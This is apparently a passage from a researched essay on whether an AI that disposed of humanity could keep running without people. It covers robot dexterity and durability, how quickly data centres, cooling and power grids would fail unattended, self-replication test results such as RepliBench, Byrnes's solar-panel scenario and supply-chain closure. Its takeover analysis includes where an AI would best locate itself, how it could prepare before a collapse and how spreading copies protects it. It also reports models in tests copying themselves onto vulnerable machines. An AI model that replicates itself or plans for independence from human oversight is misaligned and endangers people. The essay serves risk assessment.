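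Remote control can help separate the two explanations, because it shows what a robot's hardware can do when a person controls it. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them from elsewhere. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough for the job but the software wasn't. To teach its robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence had people guide a robot through 176 successful attempts. The hardware could evidently do the task, so the software caused at least some of the later failures. This supports Cotra, but only for tasks that an operator can manage with almost no sense of touch.

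Robots also generalise badly. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* says they fail quickly at tasks they have had too little training for, which is a problem with their AI. General-purpose models may help. OpenAI didn't design GPT-6 Astra for the physical world, but when someone connects it to a robotic arm and a video feed, it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Painting is a forgiving test, though, because the brush is light and a misplaced stroke breaks nothing.

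Lee's favourite example is Starship's delivery robot, a simple box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. It worked well when he saw it six years ago, and he expected it to spread quickly. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, human upkeep and thin profits. If he is right, these problems should hold back a machine with dozens of joints even more. His other example is the driverless taxi company Waymo, which took years to get from handling 99 percent of situations to handling nearly all of them. This supports a slow timetable but not his emphasis on robots' bodies, because Waymo's problem was mainly software.

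People who build robots partly support his view on hands. In Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026), Elon Musk calls the hand and forearm of Optimus "an incredibly difficult engineering challenge". Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) that robots will have to master force and inertia to work like people. Durability depends on simple parts such as wires, which eventually break if they bend repeatedly. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, which is about 15 months for a joint that bends once every two seconds without stopping.

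Lee also doubts that companies will want general-purpose robots for most jobs. A simpler machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of a task more cheaply, with a person to bring it parts and fix it when it breaks. Vermeer and colleagues favour specialised robots for safety reasons. An economy automated this way could be very productive and still need people at every mine, warehouse and power station, so an AI that killed them would have machines that could do most of each job but not all of it.

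### Touch and its substitutes

In September 2025 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built machines from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory robots, made the best-known case that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands as skilfully as people do. His essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can see the match and still feel with the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

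Tesla and Figure, an American robot maker, planned to train their robots on video of people's hands, hoping that enough data would produce dexterity as it had produced speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what people need to understand it. They could draw on long experience of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so it lacks some of the information the robot needs.

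Brooks also writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a disclosed commercial stake in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids.

One of his readers objected that a person who loses a sense she has always relied on is a poor guide to a machine that never had it. The machine could learn the same task from infrared, ultrasound or changes in electrical resistance. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentions a similar reply, that self-driving cars have cameras worse than human eyes but also have radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser). Brooks answered his reader that he wasn't arguing against any of those solutions, only against relying on ordinary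 cameras. His claim is therefore much narrower than his title. It is a strong objection to one training method, but it leaves open whether a robot with other sensors could learn.

The match experiment is compatible with the reply, because the woman did eventually light the match. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that someone without touch can't reach into a bag and pick out the right object unseen. Much repair work is like this, such as when a technician feels behind a panel for a loose connector. A robot might manage it with a small camera in its fingertip, or the owners might redesign the panel.

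Hardware has improved since Brooks wrote. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, although Ludovic Righetti of New York University says they are still less sensitive. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, for example. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off from AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds and claims to have the first hand with touch sensors over its whole surface. That output shows that companies can manufacture dexterous hands, but not how long the hands last.

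### Output and working life

Cotra asks whether, once everyone agreed that robots had good enough bodies, a yearly doubling of output would be a trend worth extrapolating. If output starts at 10,000 a year and doubles every year, the total built after $n$ years is

$$N_n = 10{,}000\,(2^n - 1).$$

| Year | Output that year | Total built |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 320,000 | 630,000 |
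| 7 | 640,000 | 1.27 million |
| 13 | 41 million | 82 million |
| 14 | 82 million | 164 million |

The total passes one million in year 7 and 100 million in year 14. Starting from Counterpoint's figure of 50,000 robots for 2026, it would pass one million in 2030 and 100 million in 2036. Some analysts expect slower growth. WAM forecasts half a million robots a year by 2030, whereas doubling every year from Counterpoint's figure would give 800,000.

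Lee grants that the spread of manufacturing is fairly predictable once it has started. His objection is that a robot might work for only a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. With steady output $P$ and a working life of $L$ years, the number of robots working at any time settles at

$$S = P \times L.$$

If a factory makes 10,000 robots a year and each lasts a week, the working stock is $S = 10{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{52}$, or about 190 robots. If each lasts ten years, the same factory eventually supports 100,000. In year 14 of the doubling example, the factories would have built 164 million robots in total, but only about 1.6 million would be working if each lasted a week.

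Lee accepts that an AI needing only a thousand robot bodies could get by with robots that break down every week. The world's robot output for 2026 would keep about 960 of them running. But he and Cotra think a self-sustaining AI population would need at least millions of bodies.

Cotra can answer that poor durability delays the outcome more than it prevents it. If robots lasted a week instead of a year, there would be 1/52 as many working at any time, and nearly six more years of doubling would make up for that. Lee's best response is that the doubling wouldn't happen, because few customers would buy a robot that lasts a week, and nobody would build the factories without customers.

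Repair changes the calculation, because a worn motor needn't mean a scrapped robot. Suppose a robot works $h$ hours between faults, a person would need $r$ hours to fix each fault, and robots work at a fraction $v$ of human speed. If robots do the repairs, the share of their working time that goes on repairing one another is

$$\frac{r}{v\,h}.$$

If a robot develops a fault every 100 hours, each repair would take a human four hours, and robots work at half human speed, then robots would spend 8 percent of their time on repairs, leaving plenty for other work. If faults came every 8 hours, repairs would take all their time. So even fairly fragile robots could keep themselves running if they had spare parts and could do the repairs. But repairing a robot means working on small screws and thin wires to fix faults that may be new, which requires both the dexterity that concerns Lee and the flexible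 intelligence that concerns Cotra.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence to look for. Cotra would lengthen her timeline for robots if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. The evidence on numbers and price has moved towards Cotra's view. Shipments are on course to triple in a year, and the average cost of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times. But Lee also asked for robots that are easy to repair, and sales of robots to dance at theme parks provide little evidence of that.

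## How long computers would keep running without people

Robots can't yet do the repair work that a data centre needs, so an AI that lost its human maintainers could run only until the equipment failed. Suppose that all human work stops everywhere at once, with buildings and machines intact. In RAND's scenarios, some people survive and the collapse takes time, but this simpler case makes it easier to see what each part of the system needs. The chips could last for years, but the power grid would probably fail in about a day, and backup supplies would add only a few days.

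| Layer | What fails first | How soon without people | What automation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | crashes, and errors that give no warning | first hard problem within weeks | restarts, isolating faulty servers |
| Chips and storage | GPU memory and processors, drives | perhaps a few percent a year | switching to spares, but no repairs |
| Cooling | chillers that don't restart after a power disturbance | hours after the disturbance | standby chillers, protective shutdown |
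| Site power | batteries, then generator fuel | hours, then a day or two | starting generators, but no refuelling |
| Grid and fuel | coal feed, gas pressure, balance of supply and demand | about a day in most of North America | brief line faults, safe shutdown of plants |

### Interruptions and dead chips

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of them. People had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest.

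An interruption can happen without any chip failing permanently. In this kind of training, thousands of chips work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all. Software then removes the suspect server, brings in a spare and restarts the job from the last saved copy. The suspect server may work again after a reset. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that operators also take servers out of service because they are slow or as a precaution, so the number of excluded servers can include some that aren't broken.

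A large cluster can also have frequent interruptions even when its chips last for years. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, if a single GPU fails once in 50,000 hours, or about six years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 30 minutes.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions in a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory faults caused 23 percent of them and faulty GPU processors 7 percent. The rest came from software bugs, network cables, drives, maintenance and many other causes. Rebooting usually cleared operating system faults. The hardest cases were numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting a fault. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

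Most of that diagnostic work is done at a keyboard, so a capable AI could probably take it over, but replacing a broken part requires physical work. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that recovery takes three hours after a software failure and three to five days after a hardware failure, though it notes that the hardware estimate may be too short for equipment in high demand. Without people to fit new parts, failed hardware would stay broken, and each failure would use up a spare.

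Better software can make the spares last longer. Salpekar and colleagues' system divides the chips into groups, so a fault takes only one group offline. On about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. An AI that only had to run, without training a successor, would need far fewer chips at once and could lose most of a large cluster before it had to stop.

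### Survival without repair

Let $N$ be the number of chips working at the start and $f$ the share of the remaining chips that fails for good each year. If nobody repairs or replaces any, the number left after $t$ years is

$$N(t) = N(1-f)^t.$$

With an illustrative $f$ of 9 percent, 62 percent of the chips remain after five years and 39 percent after ten. The figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which extrapolates from the Llama 3 run. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions there and GPU memory another 72, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Treating all 220 as permanent failures gives

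$$f \approx \frac{220}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 0.09.$$

This probably overstates the losses in that cluster, since some of the 220 chips presumably worked again. But it covers only 54 days of a chip's life, and wear could raise the rate later.

Estimates of how long the chips last vary widely. The Tom's Hardware article also quotes an unnamed Google architect who says heavily used GPUs last one to three years, so few or none would be left after five. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates five to seven years. The blogger Sean Goedecke has collected evidence for longer lives. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Goedecke also mentions an anonymous report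 of an academic cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. At that rate, at least 69 percent would remain after ten years. Companies have reasons to advertise that their old equipment still works, and an anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the survival of whole fleets of A100s is hard to reconcile with a three-year maximum.

A constant $f$ is a simplification. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that the failure rate on one of Meta's research clusters varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. At one point, a few servers with bad network links drove up the rate. Isolating such servers would leave more reliable ones running, so losses might slow until the remaining chips started to wear out.

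Servers may even fail less often without people around. In spring 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel cylinder holding 864 servers in 117 feet of water off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The team left failed servers offline. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of 855 submerged servers failed (0.7 percent), compared with eight of 135 in a parallel experiment on land (5.9 percent). The rate on land was roughly eight times higher, although with so few failures the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 24. The researchers suspected the difference was mainly because the cylinder contained dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because nobody was inside to bump into anything.

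If servers kept failing at the underwater rate, about 97 percent would still work after ten years. No one has run the experiment for that long, and the servers were older than today's AI chips, which use a lot of power. More importantly, the cylinder still depended on people outside it. People maintained the Orkney grid that supplied its electricity, and the team monitored and operated it from land. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a data centre about every five years. It has since stopped building data centres under the sea, although the head of its cloud operations said the experiment had worked.

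### Cooling

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a data centre without cooling overheats within hours. System cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, but people were maintaining the cooling throughout, so the count is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

A Microsoft data centre in Sydney came closer to running unattended in August 2023. During a thunderstorm the supply voltage dipped, all five working chillers stopped, and only one of the two standby chillers came on. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site* reports that the five didn't restart because their pumps never received the signal to run. The night team of three was too small to restart the chillers by hand in time.

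According to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), monitors reported storage failures less than two hours after the voltage dip, and the shutdown of equipment in the two affected halls began just under three hours after the dip. Microsoft said in a statement, included in Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*, that the shutdown was meant to protect the data and hardware. Some storage equipment overheated anyway. Once the computers were off, the chillers cooled down enough to restart, and staff brought nearly all the affected database servers back about nine hours after the shutdown.

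Automation therefore protected most of the hardware, but computers that are switched off can't run an AI. A copy of the AI running elsewhere might have been able to restart the site over the network once the chillers recovered, but it couldn't have replaced a broken pump. Microsoft increased the night team from three to seven while it investigated. That is still a tiny staff for a data centre, and they are mostly needed on the few nights when something goes wrong.

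### Power at the site and on the grid

When the grid fails, batteries power a site for the first minutes or hours. According to Practical Engineering (2022), a website that explains infrastructure, most telecommunications facilities have batteries that last four to eight hours, and data centres often have their own generators. Generators start automatically, but a typical tank holds only enough fuel for a day or two, and someone has to refill it. An AI spread over many sites would also lose the links between them as the telecommunications batteries ran down.

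The most detailed estimate of how long an unattended grid would last comes from an unlikely place, a reader's question about a zombie film. A power-plant engineer, SDStaff Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, goes through the main types of plant in the United States and Canada:

| Type of plant | Likely running time with nobody there | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
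| Coal | many shut down within 12–18 hours | empty bunkers, unanswered alarms |
| Gas | up to 1–3 days | falling pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear | perhaps a few days to a week | a fault that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | days or weeks | equipment failure |

A coal plant burns fuel from bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours' supply, sometimes a little more, and bulldozers refill them from a pile outside. Its control room gets a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. A gas turbine needs much less attention, and one engineer had worked at a plant where turbines ran almost unattended for three days at a time. But the turbine gets its gas through a pipeline that depends partly on electricity, so a few failed power plants could cut off the gas to many others.

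The grid would fail before its most durable plants did, because losing the less durable ones would upset the balance of supply and demand. According to the column, scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours, the grid would be unstable within 12, and most of the United States and Canada would have no power within 24. Only a few isolated sites would still have electricity after a week.

These are an experienced engineer's guesses, and the column is about two decades old. Coal supplied half of American electricity at the time and supplies much less now, so the grid might last somewhat longer today. But gas has replaced much of the coal, and according to the column, most gas pipelines would keep running for three days at best. National Geographic's estimate is similar for fossil-fuel plants, which it expects to shut down within 24 hours without a continuous fuel supply.

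Real blackouts suggest that power would fail quickly without people. In August 2003, more than 265 power plants in North America shut down within a few hours, even though trained staff were trying to prevent it. Operators isolated a working area in western New York, with nearly 6,000 megawatts, and later used it to restart the rest of the grid. SDStaff Una argues that without them, that area would have lost power too.

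In the Texas blackouts of February 2021, nine people at a time made the decisions that kept the state's grid stable, according to The Texas Tribune (2021). An AI could plausibly make such decisions, which consist largely of reading data and giving orders. Some of the work outside the control room is already automatic. Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017) describes devices called reclosers, which restore power after a temporary fault. If a line is down, however, technicians have to clear the fault and then close the breaker by hand. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) lists crews, stocks of parts, supply chains and communications among the things a grid needs to recover from a large outage, and an AI with full control of the software would still have no crews.

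Advance warning would keep computers running longer than better software would. If operators knew that staff were about to disappear, they could split the grid into islands, cut off most customers and switch off less important alarms. The column estimates that nuclear plants could then run for a year or more before refuelling. Coal plants have 45 to 60 days' fuel on hand, which could last six months or more at reduced output. These longer times assume that some operators remain at work. An AI that had planned the collapse could make similar preparations, and its best location would be near a hydroelectric dam.

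### The first layer to fail

A data centre needs chips, cooling and power all at once. If $T_{chips}$ is the time until too few chips are left, and the other terms are the times for which cooling, the grid and backup power last, the data centre runs for

$$T = \min\{T_{chips},\; T_{cooling},\; T_{grid} + T_{backup}\}.$$

Backup time adds to grid time because a generator burns little fuel until the grid goes down. Suppose enough chips to run a data centre last ten years, the grid lasts one day and the backup supply lasts two. The data centre then stops after three days at most, with nearly all its chips still working. Doubling the fuel would keep it running two days longer, but longer-lasting chips would make no difference.

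The computers might not last even three days. A failing grid's voltage would sag repeatedly in the first hours, and in Sydney a single sag stopped a data center's cooling.

The survival formula covers only chips that fail separately, so it leaves out failures of power or cooling, which stop every chip in the building at once. The chips' lifetime therefore matters to the maintainer condition in RAND's argument only if the AI has already secured its own electricity and cooling. An AI in an ordinary data centre would have only days to deal with the survivors of its attack.

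### Copying the software

Software doesn't wear out, and an AI that can move between computers could leave a failing one behind. To do this without help, it would have to find computing power, copy itself there and keep its access. The AI Security Institute tests these skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tasks, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access.

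The tasks used to test whether models can copy themselves are simplified, and a real attempt would require many successful steps in a row without anyone noticing. The AI Security Institute therefore thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. It adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to unprompted. Newer models have gone further. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that, in a test, they set up working copies of themselves on deliberately vulnerable computers, with success rates from 19 to 81 percent.

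Copying protects an AI well against separate failures. Suppose it has copies at $k$ sites, and each site has an independent probability $q$ of stopping within a month. Suppose there is also a probability $s$ of an event that stops all of them. The probability of losing every copy is

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^k.$$

With ten sites, $q = 0.5$ and no shared event, $P$ is about 0.1 percent. If $s$ is 0.9, $P$ is just over 90 percent, and a thousand more copies would barely change it. Spreading copies over several continents helps if one grid fails, because the others are separate. But if people everywhere stop work, every grid loses its operators and fuel deliveries at about the same time, so spreading the copies doesn't protect them.

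Some of the skills in the tests would also lose their value. A model can rent computing power only from a company with a working data centre. With people gone, an AI would have fewer defenders to evade, but the number of computers with electricity would shrink rapidly.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

In an online debate, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a thought experiment about an AI that didn't need the grid. Every human dies at once, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip attached to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots can build more robots from salvaged parts, and each time they salvage another chip and solar cell, the AI can start another copy of itself. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

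He thought nothing essential would. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he cited reports of GPUs that last for decades. The AI would treat its chips as irreplaceable, keeping them cool and free of dust. It could find more in nearby houses and, by his estimate, hundreds of millions in large data centres. If one robot broke, another could fix it. Crude remotely operated robots that students had built for about $20,000 could already vacuum and cook a meal, and he expected competent engineers could give them better hands. The AI would eventually have to make its own chips, which might take a very long time, but he thought it would have enough time.

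His opponent replied that power generators would break down within weeks or months of losing their human operators, that the grid would collapse within days, and that the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. The AI might know how to build new equipment, but it couldn't build anything without power. The opponent also expected the first AI systems capable of this to need much more computing than Byrnes assumed.

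Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He acknowledged that home solar systems where he lives switch themselves off when the grid fails. But he argued that a skilled electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels, so an equally skilled AI with a robot should be able to as well. His opponent said he hadn't realised the AI was off the grid. On that assumption, he agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains from scratch, slowly and with difficulty, and that it would be an existential threat if misaligned.

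The two positions were compatible. The estimates of how long unattended power plants would run support the objection to an AI in a data centre, and if anything the grid would fail sooner than the opponent said. They don't apply to a computer with its own solar panels. The concession settles the two men's disagreement, but it is not evidence that the plan would work.

Byrnes's scenario depends partly on how much electricity the AI needs, so it works much better if human-level AI turns out to need little computing. Tom's Hardware's figures for a year's sales of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs work out at an average of about 430 watts each. If a solar panel averages 80 watts over day, night and bad weather, one such chip needs six panels, plus about 6 kilowatt-hours of storage for a 14-hour night, or ten or more car batteries. A large house roof could hold those panels. Today's most capable models,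 though, typically run on many of these chips at once. A model that needed 100 would require more than 500 panels and 1,000 batteries, not counting the power for cooling or for charging the robots, and two robots would have to carry and wire them all.

Spare chips would give an AI decades to learn how to make replacements, provided that it could travel to the spares and protect them from damp and fire in buildings that nobody maintained. If 100 million chips were within reach and 9 percent of those still working failed each year, 1,000 would be left after about 120 years. Ageing would shorten that considerably, but chips in storage might last longer than chips in use.

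The scenario depends more on the robots. They would have to open unfamiliar buildings, remove fragile parts and repair each other before either broke in a way the other couldn't fix. With only two robots, a little bad luck could be enough to stop them. Byrnes's starting point is reasonable if a clever operator can make cheap hardware useful by remote control, as Cotra's side of the argument about minds and bodies implies. If motors and fingers wear out as quickly as Lee fears, the first weeks would be the most dangerous for the AI. It would also need the panels, batteries and robots in place before the grid failed.

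Byrnes also assumed that everyone was dead, though he didn't claim this was realistic. If an attack left survivors, two robots on a roof would be no threat to most of them, and any who lived nearby would want the solar panels for themselves.

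## What it would take to make new chips, power plants and robots without people

An AI with solar panels and a continent's abandoned data centres would still eventually run out of hardware to salvage. To last indefinitely, it would have to make new chips, and the power equipment and robots that keep them running. Cotra defined this self-sufficiency as a milestone in January 2026, to give forecasters a more concrete target than artificial general intelligence.

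### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls the milestone a completely self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if, after every human "suddenly dropped dead", the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves until they approached hard physical limits.

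To meet this definition, the AIs would first have to repair and replace whatever wears out. They could run more copies of themselves for a while by making their software more efficient, but further growth would require more chips, buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what humans know. RAND's maintainer condition may require much less, as long as the AI outlasts the survivors.

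An AI could have every skill on this list and still not be self-sufficient. If everyone died while people were still building and repairing the power stations, the AI might lose power before it could get enough robots there. Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition depends on how AI has been deployed as well as on what it can do. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen, not just about definitions.

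In every major sector of today's economy, removing all the people would cut output by 100 percent, according to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter. She uses *adequacy* for the point at which machines alone could first produce anything at all in a sector. For the industries that make and run AI, adequacy would not quite amount to self-sufficiency, because production also has to keep up with wear. Let $N$ be the number of working chips, $p$ the number of new chips made each year per working chip, and $f$ the share that fails each year. Then

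$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (p-f)\,N.$$

If chips that nobody repairs fail at the illustrative rate of $f = 0.09$ and $p$ is only 0.05, the stock shrinks by about 4 percent a year and halves in 17 years, even though the factories are running. The stocks of robots, pumps and transformers also shrink if $p$ is less than $f$.

### From the quartz mine to the data centre

The supply chain for a chip begins with very pure quartz, which manufacturers use for the crucibles in which they melt silicon. The purest comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary from the US Geological Survey, counts two producers there and reports that most uses have no economic substitute. According to CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, only these two companies can make the premium grade at a viable cost and scale. In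 April 2025 China announced large new deposits, but quartz from the first tests had 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 for Spruce Pine's.

An AI might get around this bottleneck by using quartz crystals grown in factories, which Goodin says could replace mined quartz. Factories already make them, but they cost about $200 a kilogram in 2025, against at most $12 for high-purity mined quartz. A company can't afford to pay 17 times as much as its competitors, but an AI with no competitors could devote the extra labour and energy to growing the crystals. Stocks of quartz would also delay a shortage. After Hurricane Helene interrupted production at Spruce Pine, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and three other large manufacturers expected no significant disruption because they had enough in reserve, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*.

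The molten silicon becomes an ingot, which machines slice into thin discs called wafers. In a fabrication plant, or fab, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on each wafer, and other machines etch them in, layer by layer. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that produce it, and customers wait many months for the most advanced tools, according to DQ India's *Who really controls chip supply?*. Another company, TSMC, is critical to making the leading chips. Lin warns in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that many other potential chokepoints get much less attention. Other plants then package and test the chips, and workers install them in a data centre.

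The semiconductor supply chain spans more than 50 countries, although six economies create most of the value, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025). This concentration partly reflects cost, since some companies may be sole suppliers only because nobody else can match their prices. An AI that took over ASML's factories intact would have to keep them, their suppliers and the ships between them running, but it wouldn't need a second supplier. It could also use older chip designs that don't require extreme ultraviolet light, though they would use more electricity for the same amount of computing.

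The industries also depend on one another, which is a harder problem. Manufacturers melt the silicon for chips and for most solar panels in crucibles made of pure quartz, so a quartz shortage would limit power as well as computing. Robots need chips, and chip factories need steady power and constant repair, so an AI couldn't perfect one of these industries and leave the others until later.

### Closure

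Engineers faced a similar problem in designing a factory for the Moon. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil and build a copy of itself in a year. If every copy did the same, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) uses the term "closure" for the factory's ability to supply everything it needs, including materials, energy and the information to control the work. To check the parts, an engineer would take the factory apart and ask whether the factory could make each piece. *Are self-replicating machines feasible?* adds that the factory must make every tool it uses to make those pieces.

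Several earlier studies had found that factories in space could reach 90 to 96 percent closure in particular kinds of production. NASA's group called the remaining parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because a factory needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them. Earth could send these to the Moon cheaply because they are light. An AI that had killed everyone would have no supplier for them, including the microelectronics it runs on.

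The last few percent can be disproportionately expensive even for raw materials. For each chemical element $n$, NASA calculates how many kilograms of soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of product:

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n},$$

where $O_n$ is the element's share of the product, $I_n$ its share of the soil, and $E_n$ the fraction that the process recovers, which the study sets at 93 percent. Lunar soil is 13.2 percent iron but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. For a machine that is half iron and 1 percent copper, the iron requires about 4 kilograms of soil and the copper about 750. If the other elements are as easy to extract as iron, the factory gets 99 percent of its material from the first 4 kilograms and needs over 180 times as much soil for the last 1 percent.

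NASA found the same pattern in realistic mixtures. Closure passed 90 percent with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms for a mixture of 84 elements based on American industry, but only 45 kilograms for a lunar design restricted to 18 elements. The problem would be milder on Earth, where mines have concentrated ores and an AI could melt down the copper in old buildings. But a system that uses fewer and more common elements would still be easier to close.

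Parts are harder because each new machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how filling one gap in a factory may create others, because the machine that fills it also needs manufacturing and running. Suppose a design starts with $n_0$ kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average $m$ kinds that aren't yet on the list. The list grows to

$$n_0(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{n_0}{1-m} \qquad (m<1).$$

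A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if $m$ is 0.5 and to 100,000 if it is 0.99. If $m$ is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible.

The chain of machines needed to make other machines must end somewhere, because the world's industry already makes all of its own machines, with people running them. Freitas and Zachary concluded that a system of machines could plausibly, in theory, make everything it needs to reproduce itself, but that the minimum size of such a system was unknown. The size matters because an AI that had to keep most of the present economy going would need robots at thousands of sites, while one that had designed a compact substitute might need them at only a few. But someone would first have to build and debug that substitute while people were still around to fill its gaps.

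A factory can automate most of its labour and still need people. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, due to open in late 1980, where robots would make other robots with almost no human intervention, but the plan still included 100 supervisory staff.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Information closure may be the hardest kind for the chip industry, because experienced workers know things that no manual contains. In a debate with Cotra, Lee thought it quite possible that if every semiconductor employee disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing one problem. Lee expects similar gaps in knowledge throughout the economy.

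This is a strong example because the people trying to restart the fabs would have good hands, working power stations and general intelligence. If they still needed decades, better robots wouldn't be enough for an AI. But Lee's figure is a guess, and he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view of how much automation would help.

Cotra makes two replies. First, companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, because automating the work would be profitable. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and attempts to build fabs in the United States have run into a shortage of suitably trained people. An AI that had learned the Taiwanese technicians' skills could help with both problems. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that companies have already automated most routine tasks. The remaining staff are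 there partly because machines break at night and someone has to know how to fix them. An AI would learn little about such repairs from records of routine production, so its training would have to include many breakdowns.

Collier pointed out during the debate that companies also have less financial incentive to train an AI on every obscure component that a chip factory relies on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work of making those components, much as language models learned essay writing and coding from one broad body of training data.

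Her second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it doesn't need the experts. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This doesn't require anyone to have recorded what the experts know, but it takes time and working equipment. If a full trial of a chip-making process took three months, the AI could run only 40 trials in a row in ten years. It could test many variations at once if it had enough machines and didn't ruin them.

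The two replies cover different situations. Lee's example hardly applies if AI is already running the fabs when people disappear, because the knowledge would still be there. But an AI that takes over fabs people were still running would have to rely on trial and error, and Lee's example is a fair guide to how hard that would be.

### Ten years or fifty

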